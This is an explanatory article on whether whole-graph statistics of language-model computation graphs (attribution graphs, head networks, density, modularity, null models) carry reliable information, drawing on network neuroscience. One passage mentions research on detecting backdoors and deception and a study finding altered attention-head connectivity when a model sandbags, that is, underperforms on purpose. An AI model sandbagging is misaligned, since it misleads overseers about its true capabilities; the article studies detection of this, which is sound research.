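# Whole-Network Statistics of a Neural Network's Computation and What They Can Show

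## What a whole-network statistic is and what would make it informative

A neural network, such as a language model, computes its output through many small parts that feed into one another. Researchers can represent that computation as a graph, in which nodes stand for the parts and edges connect pairs that are related in some way. An edge may have a direction, a weight and a sign. A whole-network statistic, or whole-graph statistic, is a number or short list of numbers calculated from all the graph's nodes and edges. The simplest is density, the share of possible edges that are present. Others measure how strongly the graph divides into groups or how short the paths between nodes are. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, disagree about whether these statistics give reliable information about a model or mostly reflect choices made in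 constructing the graph.

A graph with six nodes, A to F, is small enough to check by hand. A, B and C all connect to one another, as do D, E and F, and one more edge joins C to D. Seven of the fifteen possible pairs have an edge, so the density is 7/15, or about 0.47. The graph contains two triangles, and six of its seven edges join nodes in the same group of three. These are all facts about the whole graph. A local feature instead belongs to a single identifiable component. Examples are the number of connections C has, which is three, and how strongly C activates when the model processes a certain sentence.

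Replacing the edges A–B and E–F with A–E and B–F leaves the density at 7/15 and every node with as many connections as before, but it removes both triangles, and only four of the seven edges stay inside the old groups. Counting connections node by node would not detect this change. If A and C instead trade places in the original graph, every whole-graph statistic keeps its value, because none of them depends on which node is which. If C were the neuron that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, the statistics would not show that.

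### A transformer's parts as nodes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately using simple units called neurons. Finally, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit.

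Any of these parts can serve as a node. Graphs of attention heads are fairly small, since a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has only 1,024 heads. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses heads as nodes for models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Models have far more neurons than heads. *ADAG* (2026), a system that automatically writes descriptions of such graphs, uses three kinds of nodes: input tokens, output logits, and the MLP neurons with enough influence on the output.

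Neurons can be hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the model's activity as sparse features. Only a few of these features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the model's activations, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace how one feature influences another (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of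 building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders, which weakens the case for using features instead of neurons.

Transcoders are the usual raw material for an attribution graph, a graph of estimated influence that researchers build for one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper behind much of the later work, start by replacing the MLPs with a transcoder whose features can write to all later layers. They then hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the model had on that prompt, and add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. With these things frozen, each feature's effect on later features is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

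A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the total strength of the linear routes from s to t. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the corrections (which the authors call error nodes) and the output logits.

One of their prompts introduces a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and breaks off after the first letter of its acronym. The model continues with "DAG". In the attribution graph, three paths start from the words Digital, Analytics and Group, run through features that promote the first letter of each word, and meet at features that promote the token "DAG". Interpretability researchers call such a structure a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour.

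Even a short prompt can give an attribution graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune each graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour, but the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A summary number is appealing in good part because that is too many edges to read by eye.

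### The borrowing from brain research

Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty about twenty years earlier. Scanners and anatomical tracing were producing tables of connections, between single cells or whole regions, that were too large to inspect. *Application of Graph Theory for Identifying Connectivity Patterns in Human Brain Networks* dates the turning point to 2005, when Olaf Sporns and colleagues proposed a "human connectome", a full wiring map of the brain. By 2007 there were enough results for Stam and Reijneveld to suggest, in *Graph theoretical analysis of complex networks in the brain*, that both the brain's anatomy and its activity might have a small-world structure, with tight local clustering and short routes overall.

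Two years later, Bullmore and Sporns (2009) set the agenda with *Complex brain networks*, which gathered findings of small-world structure, highly connected hubs and modules, both in the whole human brain and at the cellular scale in other animals. Researchers had already used graph statistics to quantify abnormalities in schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, and Bullmore and Sporns thought the same statistics might one day mark genetic risk or measure a drug's effect. The hope of judging a model's honesty from its wiring is quite similar.

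Bassett and Sporns (2017), in *Network Neuroscience*, gave the field its name and noted that critics had already examined how sensitive the measures were to the definition of nodes and edges. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, evaluated papers from ten journals over five years and judged that 56% contained at least one circular analysis, meaning that they presented as a discovery something that followed from already known facts about brain networks. Extrapolating to a decade of literature, Rubinov roughly estimates that more than three thousand studies contain such an analysis.

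Interpretability researchers are adopting this toolkit, and they should keep this record in mind as they do. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper with no experiments of its own, argues for adopting it without claiming that transformers resemble brains. The paper instead compares neuroscience and interpretability as fields. Both began with parts that a researcher could name, count and remove, found that single units mix several signals, and then ran into phenomena that depend on how the parts connect. Researchers also have more graphs to study, because Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* release gave those outside the company the tools to generate attribution graphs themselves. The borrowing has been quick. In mid-2025, *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) still listed small-worldness and modularity among the properties it had not yet looked for in its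 graphs of correlated neurons. By the autumn of 2026, other groups had measured both in graphs of attention heads.

### What a statistic might be evidence for

These papers make different kinds of claims, and success with one kind does not carry over to another. Some claims are about capability, namely that models with a higher value of the statistic do better at some task. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, report this for a small-world index and reasoning questions, both across different models and across training checkpoints of a single model. Other claims are about a single output, namely that the graph for a prompt can be used to tell whether the model's answer is wrong. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* includes an application of this type, detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

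The most ambitious claims are that a whole-network statistic can reveal safety-relevant properties, such as whether a model is deceiving its users or contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found that when a model underperforms on purpose, the connections within groups of its attention heads become sparser. They worked with groups partly because one statistic over the entire graph cannot show where a change happens.

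Each kind of claim has its own mundane alternative explanation. Larger models tend to be more capable and also have more heads, so any statistic that changes with size will appear to track capability. Harder questions may be longer, and attribution graphs grow with prompt length. Prompting a model to fail takes different words from prompting it to succeed, and that difference would change the model's internal activity whether or not the model was being deceptive.

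### Relations or components

Arithmetic gives a clear example of why the relations between features matter. When Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features represent the approximate size of the sum, others represent its final digit, 5, and the two paths combine to give 95. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model confidently answered 98, with the correct tens digit but the wrong ones digit. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers, so a complete list of the features, without their connections, would not explain how the model reached 95. *A Path Already Walked* adds further cases in which a list of parts might not be enough. In one, other components take over after researchers remove an attention head. In another, extra training changes a model's behaviour while most of its weights stay nearly the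 same.

On the other hand, there is a good deal of evidence that a few components produce most of a given behaviour. Arora and colleagues could control a model's subject-verb agreement with a circuit of about a hundred MLP neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that a small subgraph usually accounts for most of the significant paths from input to output, which is why pruning works. If a hundred neurons produce a behaviour, a statistic computed over every component mostly describes components that have nothing to do with it. On this view, it is more sensible to find and measure those hundred neurons.

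The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The addition circuit is relational, but it consists of particular relations between particular features, and a number computed from the entire graph might not reflect it. So the argument from relations supports studying circuits. It supports studying whole-graph statistics only if the behaviour also changes the wiring widely enough to shift a total or an average. This may be true of only some behaviours, and experiments are needed to determine which.

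### Four tests

The four tests below draw heavily on the failure conditions in *A Path Already Walked* and on the mistakes that Rubinov found in brain research. A statistic that passes all four deserves some trust, but most published results address only one or two.

A comparison between models based on a whole-network statistic should hold under reasonable changes in how the graph is built, because a single prompt has no single correct graph. For one analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length from input to output of 2.3 with a transcoder that writes across layers and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For an acronym prompt, the same pruning method left 27 nodes at one threshold and 236 at another. None of these figures is a mistake, but each describes the model and the method together. If model X scores above model Y at one threshold and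 below it at the next, the statistic has not distinguished the models. *A Path Already Walked* therefore asks authors to declare their nodes, their rule for turning signed or directed effects into edges, their prompts, their standard of comparison and the behaviour they mean to predict. It warns that without these declarations, such claims "mainly report preprocessing choices."

One test of a whole-network statistic is whether it exceeds its value in a matched null model. A null model is a set of randomised graphs that keep chosen properties of the real one and scramble the rest, which shows what value the statistic would take by chance. The edge swap in the six-node graph above is one step of a standard method for making these graphs. It changes the wiring but keeps each node's number of connections, and in practice it is repeated many times. *Comparing two classes of biological distribution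 systems using network analysis*, for example, rewires each edge about fifteen times, makes ten randomised copies of each network and compares the real value with the average over those copies.

With six nodes, we can count every case. There are 54 ways to wire the nodes so that each keeps its original number of connections. Six of those graphs contain two triangles, 24 contain one and 24 contain none, for an average of two-thirds of a triangle per graph. The original graph has two, which is three times the average expected by chance. But one random graph in nine has just as many, so the excess is weak evidence of anything. In a larger graph, a threefold excess would be much less likely to arise by chance.

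Deciding what the null model should preserve is harder, and the choice can determine the result. Váša and Mišić (2022), in *Null models in network neuroscience*, describe a range from liberal nulls, which preserve few properties of the network, to conservative ones, which preserve many. Rubinov built a toy brain network and tested it for a "controllable core", a set of regions that need little stimulation to become active. The core looked real when compared with randomised networks that preserved only the number of connections at each node (effect 0.30, p < 0.01). When the randomised networks also preserved the known modules, the effect shrank to 0.02 and the p-value rose to 0.36, because the core was a by-product of the modules.

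A whole-network statistic should predict something that component counts and local features don't. It can pass a test against a strict null model and still be useless if something simpler predicts the same behaviour equally well. To check this, a researcher fits a predictor to simple counts (nodes, edges, tokens in the prompt) and the best available local features, then adds the whole-network statistic and sees whether predictions improve on held-out data. *A Path Already Walked* would count a topology claim as failed if it adds nothing to component counts. Local features belong in the baseline too, because the dispute is largely about them and a weak baseline makes the test very easy to pass.

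A whole-network statistic is more informative if intervening on the structure it describes changes the network's behaviour. A correlation leaves open the possibility that the structure is real but has no effect on behaviour. Rubinov compares such a structure to the sound of the heart, which turbulent blood flow reliably produces but which does nothing to pump blood. Brain researchers can seldom manipulate a whole network to test for an effect. Researchers can inspect and remove every component of a transformer, so they have less excuse for stopping at a correlation. These interventions also need controls. When Niyigaba and colleagues switched off the heads that had lost the most connections, they compared the effect with that of switching off equally many heads chosen at random, from the same layers, or to have similar numbers of connections.

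Even a well-controlled removal is ambiguous, because switching off a head deletes both its edges and its own contribution to the output. If behaviour changes, the cause may be the loss of that contribution rather than the head's place in the graph. Blocking only what one component passes to another, while both keep working, comes closer to testing the connection between them.

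## Turning a model into a graph

To draw a transformer as a graph, a researcher has to decide what the nodes are, what an edge means, whether edges have a sign and a direction, and which prompts to average over.

### Nodes

The choice of nodes sets the size of the graph. Pythia-14M, a tiny research model, has only 24 attention heads and six MLP blocks. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders for the model Gemma2-2B that have 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total.

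A component can also be one node for the whole prompt or a separate node for each token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) found that circuits need fewer edges to reproduce a model's behaviour if each edge can be included at some token positions and left out at others. Nodes with different names may be nearly the same thing, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

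Neuroscientists have measured how much the choice of nodes matters. They usually divide the brain into regions using an atlas, or parcellation, and treat each region as a node. *Graph theory approaches to functional network organization in brain disorders*, a review of 106 studies, counted at least 50 parcellations, with 10 to 67,632 nodes. In *Parcellation-induced variation of empirical and simulated brain connectomes*, Domhof, Jung and colleagues (2021) applied 19 parcellations to scans of the same 200 people. With more regions, the modularity of the wiring graphs tended to rise while their clustering fell, even though both statistics are supposed to measure how segregated a network is. Correcting for the number of regions removed much of the variation in these two statistics, but most of the other statistics still differed between parcellations about as much as before.

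The choice of nodes can change the qualitative conclusion. *Degree distributions in mesoscopic and macroscopic functional brain networks* (2009) describes conflicting earlier results. Researchers who used voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain scan) as nodes had found scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have far more connections than the rest. Researchers who used anatomical regions had found fewer very highly connected nodes than a scale-free network would have. In *Impact of brain parcellation on prediction performance*, one atlas gave high modularity for the brain's wiring but low modularity for its activity, so its effect on modularity wasn't a consistent bias that could be corrected for.

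However, some normalised statistics can change little when the choice of nodes changes modestly. In *Reproducibility of graph measures at the subject level using resting‐state fMRI*, going from 50 to 100 regions per hemisphere moved a normalised path length only from 1.121 to 1.129, and a normalised clustering value from 1.032 to 1.031. But this was a twofold change within one family of atlases, and going from attention heads to sparse features is a much bigger step.

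### Edges from wiring, correlation and influence

Rubinov and Sporns (2010) follow the neuroscientist Karl Friston in dividing the connections between nodes in a brain network into three kinds. Anatomical connections, which most researchers call structural, are the physical wiring. Functional connections are correlations between the activity of two nodes, and effective connections are causal influences of one node on another. *A Path Already Walked* lists the transformer equivalents as weights for structural connections, correlated activations for functional connections, and patching for effective connections. In patching, a researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and on an altered one, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and records what changes downstream.

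Before anyone applied graph methods to language models, studies of other neural networks already differed in how they grouped neurons. Niyigaba and colleagues note that Watanabe and colleagues (2018) and Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped neurons by their weights, while Hod and colleagues (2021) and Lange and colleagues (2022) grouped them by correlated activity.

Three hypothetical units are enough to make the graphs differ. Unit A has activation a. Unit B copies it, so b = a. Unit C responds only to the part of a above 2, so c = max(0, a − 2). Four prompts give a the values 1, 2, 3 and 4.

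The weights connect A to B and A to C, which makes two edges. Across the four prompts, B takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and C takes the values 0, 0, 1, 2. Their correlation is 0.94, so the functional graph has a third edge between B and C, although neither affects the other. Setting A to zero on the prompt where a = 1 changes B but not C, which was already zero, so the effective graph for that prompt has one edge. The same network therefore has one, two or three connected pairs, depending on how edges are defined.

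Which graph to use depends on the question. A graph built from weights shows which influences are possible, and one built from correlations shows which parts tend to be active together. To find out what a part did on a particular prompt, a researcher has to intervene on that part.

Intervening on every pair of components is expensive, so researchers often use gradients, which measure how much a downstream activation changes when an upstream one changes very slightly. *A Path Already Walked* defines an edge of this sort as

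EC(A→B) = average over prompts of ‖J‖²,

where J is the table of derivatives of B's activations with respect to A's, and ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. The paper calls this a proxy for effective connectivity because a gradient describes tiny changes and patching makes large ones. The difference is visible in the three units. When a = 3, C changes one for one with A, so extrapolating the gradient predicts that setting A to zero will lower C by 3. In fact C is only at 1, and it falls by 1.

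*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) separates three steps: showing that a component has a causal effect, establishing what role it plays, and working out how the components are organised. An effective-connectivity graph built from real interventions records causal effects, so a claim about organisation needs evidence beyond the graph.

### Sign and direction

Suppose that feature F raises the activation of feature H by 5 and feature G lowers it by 5. In a signed graph, the total input to H is 5 + (−5) = 0. In an unsigned graph, which uses absolute values, it is 5 + 5 = 10. Squaring the weights, as the gradient proxy does, gives 25 + 25 = 50. Depending on which weights the researcher uses, H could look like an isolated node or a hub.

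The signed total of 0 and the absolute total of 10 are both meaningful, because removing F and G together leaves H unchanged, while removing either one alone shifts it by 5. The same problem arises when a researcher averages an edge's influence over prompts. If the influence is +5 on one prompt and −5 on another, the signed average is 0 and the average of the absolute values is 5. Keeping separate graphs for positive and negative influences avoids the cancellation while still distinguishing the two.

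Brain researchers have not settled on one way to handle negative correlations. Domhof and colleagues discarded them when summing each region's connections but kept them in a separate term when calculating modularity. *Reproducibility of graph measures at the subject level using resting‐state fMRI* used their absolute values.

Direction is simpler because influence runs only from earlier components to later ones within a single pass through a transformer. Correlations have no direction, so a functional graph loses this information. In a directed graph, the architecture limits the values a statistic can take. If n nodes have a fixed order, only half of the n(n − 1) directed pairs can have an edge, so a density formula that divides by all of them cannot give a value above 0.5. Early components also have more possible outgoing edges than late ones, whatever the model has learned.

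### Two constructions compared

In *Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics*, Rocchetti (2025) used interventions to build graphs of Pythia-14M at 143 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The nodes were mainly attention heads and MLP blocks. The only prompt was the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, which repeats the name Dursley several times. Rocchetti cut it off after "The Durs", so the correct next token was "ley".

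To test for an edge, Rocchetti recorded the output of a later component, ran the model again with an earlier component's output set to zero, and compared the two outputs of the later component using their cosine similarity, S. This is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The edge has the weight

w = 1 − S,

and it exists only if S is below a threshold, for which Rocchetti tried six values from 0.1 to 1.0.

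These edges are directed but unsigned, since any change in the output's direction gives a positive weight. They also miss some large effects. If removing a head halves a later component's output without changing its direction, S is still 1 and there is no edge.

The graph gained nodes and edges rapidly over roughly the first 20,000 training steps, while the logit for "ley" rose steeply. The number of nodes then started to fall, and both nodes and edges declined between about 60,000 and 80,000 steps, around when the logit began to improve more slowly. The edge weights became more unequal, with a few strong connections and many weak ones, and the paths between components became shorter. Density fluctuated without a clear trend. Rocchetti interprets the sequence as exploration, then consolidation, then refinement.

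That interpretation is plausible, but it is based on several curves bending at similar times in one training run, on one prompt. Rocchetti lists the single small model, the single input and the use of zeros as limitations, and suggests averaging over many inputs.

The results for individual components include two findings that the density would not show. After about 10,000 training steps, the input embedding and the first MLP block nearly always had the strongest outgoing influence. Rocchetti takes this to be a basic pattern in which early components broadcast information. Layer order may partly explain it, because these two components come before almost all the others and so have the most later components to influence. The components receiving the most influence changed several times during training, which layer order can't explain.

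Sun and colleagues built a very different kind of graph, which they call NeuroCogMap. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that responded to similar texts and called the groups "parcels", a term from brain research. Unlike a brain parcel, which is a continuous piece of tissue, a NeuroCogMap parcel is a set of features that can come from different layers.

The graph for Gemma2-2B has 270 parcels. This number was chosen because it had the highest combined score among the multiples of ten from 10 to 300. Forty per cent of the score measured how well the features clustered. The rest measured whether the parcels had good, non-overlapping descriptions, and relied heavily on a language model's judgement. The number of nodes therefore depends partly on how easily people can describe them.

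Each feature has a decoder direction, which is what it contributes when the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity, and an encoder direction, which is the pattern that makes it active. For a feature f and a feature g in a later layer, the edge weight is the cosine similarity between f's decoder direction and g's encoder direction. The weight of the edge between two parcels is the average over all such pairs of their features.

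The formula doesn't use a prompt, and Sun and colleagues call the result a structural connectome. But it differs from literal wiring, because the directions come from the autoencoders rather than the model, and the parcels depend on which texts the researchers used. A high similarity may also mean only that the same concept is present in both layers, without any computation between them. Positive and negative similarities can cancel in the average, as +5 and −5 did above. In another analysis, Sun and colleagues kept the 10% of edges with the largest absolute weights and ignored sign and direction, which made strong negative edges indistinguishable from strong positive ones.

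The same team also built functional graphs from correlations between parcels' activity across the tokens of an answer. They used the structural graph to help interpret these because correlated activity does not establish that one parcel influences another.

There is decent evidence that the parcels are meaningful groups. The texts that most activated a parcel had an average similarity of 0.638 to one another and 0.433 to the top texts of other parcels, and strengthening a parcel's features tended to push the model's output towards the function in the parcel's description. This is much stronger evidence for the nodes than for the edges between them.

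### What an attribution graph leaves out

Attribution graphs avoid several of these problems because their edges are signed, directed and specific to one prompt. However, they describe a replacement model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that error nodes make the replacement model match the original exactly, but only on the chosen prompt. On another prompt, those corrections would be wrong.

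The errors are sizeable. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training transcoders that write across layers, reports that these transcoders typically explain 70 to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Their replacement score is about 0.8, meaning that about four-fifths of the influence from the input tokens to the output passes through features and avoids the error nodes. Their completeness score, which is less strict, is about 0.95. It measures how much of the influence arriving at each node comes directly from something other than an error node. Small losses compound along a path, so if each step kept 95% of the influence, four steps would keep about 81%.

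Researchers sometimes calculate these scores after discarding more of the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) counts only features that its method has placed in a labelled group, so its scores are not comparable with those for a full graph.

The interpretable part of a circuit can reproduce even less of a model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* discusses circuits of sparse autoencoder features with a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning they reproduced about a fifth of the behaviour under study. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

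A replacement model may not match the original model's predictions well even when each transcoder closely matches its MLP's outputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures the two kinds of match separately and shows that they can diverge.

The graph also omits some things by design. Because the method freezes the attention patterns, the graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did. If a model refuses a request because one head attends to a dangerous word, the graph does not show what caused that attention. The software package *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* includes only features with non-zero activation, so it leaves out any feature that matters because something switched it off. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) further limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential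 feature nodes, partly to save memory.

These omissions affect whole-graph statistics. Each layer has one error node per token position, so a 20-token prompt in an 18-layer model has 360 of them before pruning, whatever the prompt is about. Excluding them changes the node count, the density and the paths.

### Prompts and the stability of circuits

Averaging over many prompts should give a more general graph than Rocchetti's, which came from a single passage, but only if the model uses roughly the same edges for each prompt. The best evidence on whether it does comes from circuit discovery, in which researchers score every edge for its importance to a task and keep the highest-scoring ones.

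Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested a popular family of scoring methods in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching an edge by multiplying the change in its activation by a gradient. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the altered prompt and the normal one. For GPT-2 small, the researchers also calculated the exact effects of patching, which varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The approximation therefore adds to variation already present in the model.

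Méloux and colleagues then made 100 new datasets by sampling the original examples with replacement, and ran circuit discovery on each. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. The average index across models and tasks was 0.561. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

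Changing the settings could matter more than changing the data. One task asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to complete a year later than the one in the prompt. Five of the seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 20% of inputs, yet these circuits ranged in size from 10 to 23, and their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 0.571. They were equally good by the usual measure, so a researcher could have published any of them. An overlap of 0.071 on another task, identifying who receives something in a story, is weaker evidence because all the circuits for that task were poor, disagreeing with the model on at least 69% of inputs.

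When different circuits are found for the same behaviour, the cause may be noise, which more data or better methods could reduce. It may also be that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a tiny network that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly, with an average of 535.8 possible interpretations each. A language model may be more constrained, but this result is a reason not to assume that a behaviour has exactly one circuit.

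Better scoring helps with the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out a flaw in EAP-IG, which multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the steps, when the gradient is 4, and rises to 1 in the second half, when the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × 2 = 2, although the activation changed only while the gradient was 0. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step, which gives 0. On fresh samples from the same task, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

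CEAP did not remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. If half the prompts use one set of edges and half use another, the averaged graph contains both sets at about half strength and doesn't resemble the graph for any single prompt.

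Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, found fairly stable circuits after paraphrasing, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799. The results may differ because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences.

Whole-graph statistics may still be stable when individual edges are not, since two graphs can share few edges and have the same density or modularity. That stability would count in favour of these statistics. Researchers can test for it by recalculating the statistic for every resampled dataset and every reasonable setting, and reporting the spread.

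### What to declare before making a claim

To address this freedom, *A Path Already Walked* asks authors to declare their choices in what it calls a graph contract. Besides naming the nodes, prompts and target behaviour, they should say whether signed effects go into separate graphs or become unsigned, and should not apply a statistic for undirected graphs to directed ones without saying so. For statistics that treat each edge as either present or absent, they should state a threshold or target density, and a rule for pairs of nodes with no path between them. The null model should preserve the architecture, density, number of connections per node and layer order. Rocchetti's finding about early components would need to be tested against a null model that preserves layer order.

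The workshop paper also proposes eight tests, each with a condition under which the idea fails.

| Proposed test | Prediction | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Small-world scaling | Graphs of influence are more small-world than matched null graphs, and summaries of hubs improve prediction | The index is at the null level and hub summaries add nothing to measures of single units |
| Rich club | Highly connected components connect to one another unusually often and tend to be important | There is no excess over the null, or the overlap with important components is at chance |
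| Modularity | Groups in the graph match independently labelled functions, such as copying or refusal | The match is at chance |
| Communication | A mixture of routing rules predicts behaviour better than any one rule | A single rule does as well |
| Motifs | Fine-tuned models with similar behaviour have similar patterns of small recurring subgraphs | The patterns disappear against a calibrated null |
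| Steering | Nodes that control theory picks out match the steering targets found by patching | The two sets do not overlap |
| Cost and efficiency | Trained models balance computing cost and efficiency better than matched alternatives | Other reasonable definitions of cost remove the effect |
| Changing topology | Stretches of text produce recurring states of connectivity that relate to behaviour | The states do not predict behaviour on new data |

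The paper tests none of these predictions on a transformer. It rates small-world scaling and the rich club as the most direct to test, and the last two rows as exploratory. These ratings reflect how easily each method transfers from brain research, not how likely the prediction is to be true.

The paper's failure conditions could be stricter. For small-world scaling, its table requires two things to go wrong. The worked example, which uses attention heads as nodes and patching effects as edges, has the better rule, because failing against either the null model or component counts is enough.

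*A Path Already Walked* recommends that a first experiment use two or three model families, one family of prompts and one type of node, and build both a patching graph and a correlation graph from the same components. If only one graph gave a positive result, researchers would know that the finding depended on how they defined an edge.

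## Density and size as measures and as confounds

A graph's density and number of nodes can be informative themselves, but they also affect most other statistics. When two graphs differ in clustering or path length, the only reason may be that one is larger or denser.

### Defining density

In an undirected graph, N nodes form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If E of those pairs have an edge, the density is

D = 2E / (N(N − 1)).

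The mean degree k is the average number of edges at a node. Each edge has two ends, so k = 2E/N and the density is D = k/(N − 1). In a directed graph an edge can run either way between two nodes, so there are N(N − 1) possible edges and D = E/(N(N − 1)). One map of the macaque visual cortex has 30 nodes and 311 of the 870 possible directed connections, a density of 0.36.

Dividing the number of edges by the number of directed pairs of nodes gives a density below 0.5 in a transformer, because edges can only run from earlier layers to later ones. Pythia-14M has six layers of four attention heads, so only 240 of the 552 directed pairs of heads can have an edge, and the maximum density is 0.43. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the maximum is 0.48. Dividing by the number of edges the architecture allows is better, because a graph with every allowed edge then has a density of 1 in any model.

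### How size and density drive other statistics

The clustering coefficient C is the probability that two neighbours of a node also have an edge between them. The characteristic path length L is the average number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes. In a random graph, where every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, both follow approximately from N and k:

C ≈ k/(N − 1) and L ≈ ln N / ln k.

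Clustering equals density here because two neighbours of a node are no more likely to be connected than any other pair. The path length formula comes from counting the nodes reached at each step. A node reaches about k others in one step and k² in two, so it reaches all N after L steps, where k^L = N.

| Nodes (N) | Mean degree (k) | Clustering | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
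| 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 2.3 |

In a random graph with 100 nodes, doubling the mean degree from 10 to 20 doubles the clustering. The graph has no specialised local groups at either density, so a researcher who took high clustering as a sign of them would wrongly conclude that specialisation had doubled.

*Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory* (van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer, 2010) explains that correcting for size is difficult because these formulas depend on how the graph is organised. In a ring lattice, where nodes sit in a circle and connect only to their nearest neighbours, path length grows in proportion to N rather than its logarithm, and clustering hardly depends on size. To correct for size, a researcher would need to know how the graph is organised, which is usually what the study was meant to discover.

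Every statistic that van Wijk and colleagues simulated depended at least slightly on N and k. Several settled to nearly constant values in graphs with more than about 200 nodes or a mean degree above 25. Many attribution graphs of language models are larger than that, so some of these effects may be weaker in them than in graphs from brain scans, which commonly have 90 regions.

### What each remedy costs

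Brain researchers usually begin with a table of correlations between every pair of regions. The most direct way to turn this table into a graph is to draw an edge wherever the correlation exceeds a fixed threshold. But people differ in how strong their correlations are overall, so the same threshold can produce graphs of different densities. In an example from course slides of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping, a threshold of 0.20 gave a patient's graph a density of 53% and a control's a density of 75%. A gap that large would change clustering and path length even if the two brains had the same organisation. Repeating the analysis at several thresholds does not solve this, because the gap can persist at all of them.

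The main alternative is to fix the density, also called proportional thresholding, for example by keeping the strongest 20% of connections in each person. For the same patient and control, this required thresholds of 0.31 and 0.42, so a correlation of 0.35 would count as an edge in the patient but not in the control. Van Wijk and colleagues warn that fixing the density can add noise to a weakly connected network and remove real connections from a strongly connected one. In their simulations, clustering and path length changed little with network size when density was constant, but the number of hubs still increased.

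Weighted graphs need no threshold because they keep every correlation as an edge weight. But a difference in overall correlation strength between two networks still affects their statistics, much as a difference in the number of edges would.

Researchers also try to remove size effects by dividing a statistic by its average in random graphs with the same N and k, but this can make the effects worse. A ring lattice with a mean degree of 10 has a clustering coefficient of 0.67 whether it has 100 nodes or 200. The random graphs have coefficients of 0.10 and 0.05, so the normalised value doubles from 6.6 to 13.3 even though the lattice's organisation is unchanged. The small-world index uses the same kind of ratio. For scans of the same five people, it was 7.84 with 998 regions and 1.84 with 66, though further simulations suggested that size alone did not explain the whole difference.

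Comparing a graph with a null model of randomised copies can show that its clustering is higher than chance would produce. But a graph at 13 times the chance level isn't necessarily more clustered than one at 7 times, unless the two have the same size and density.

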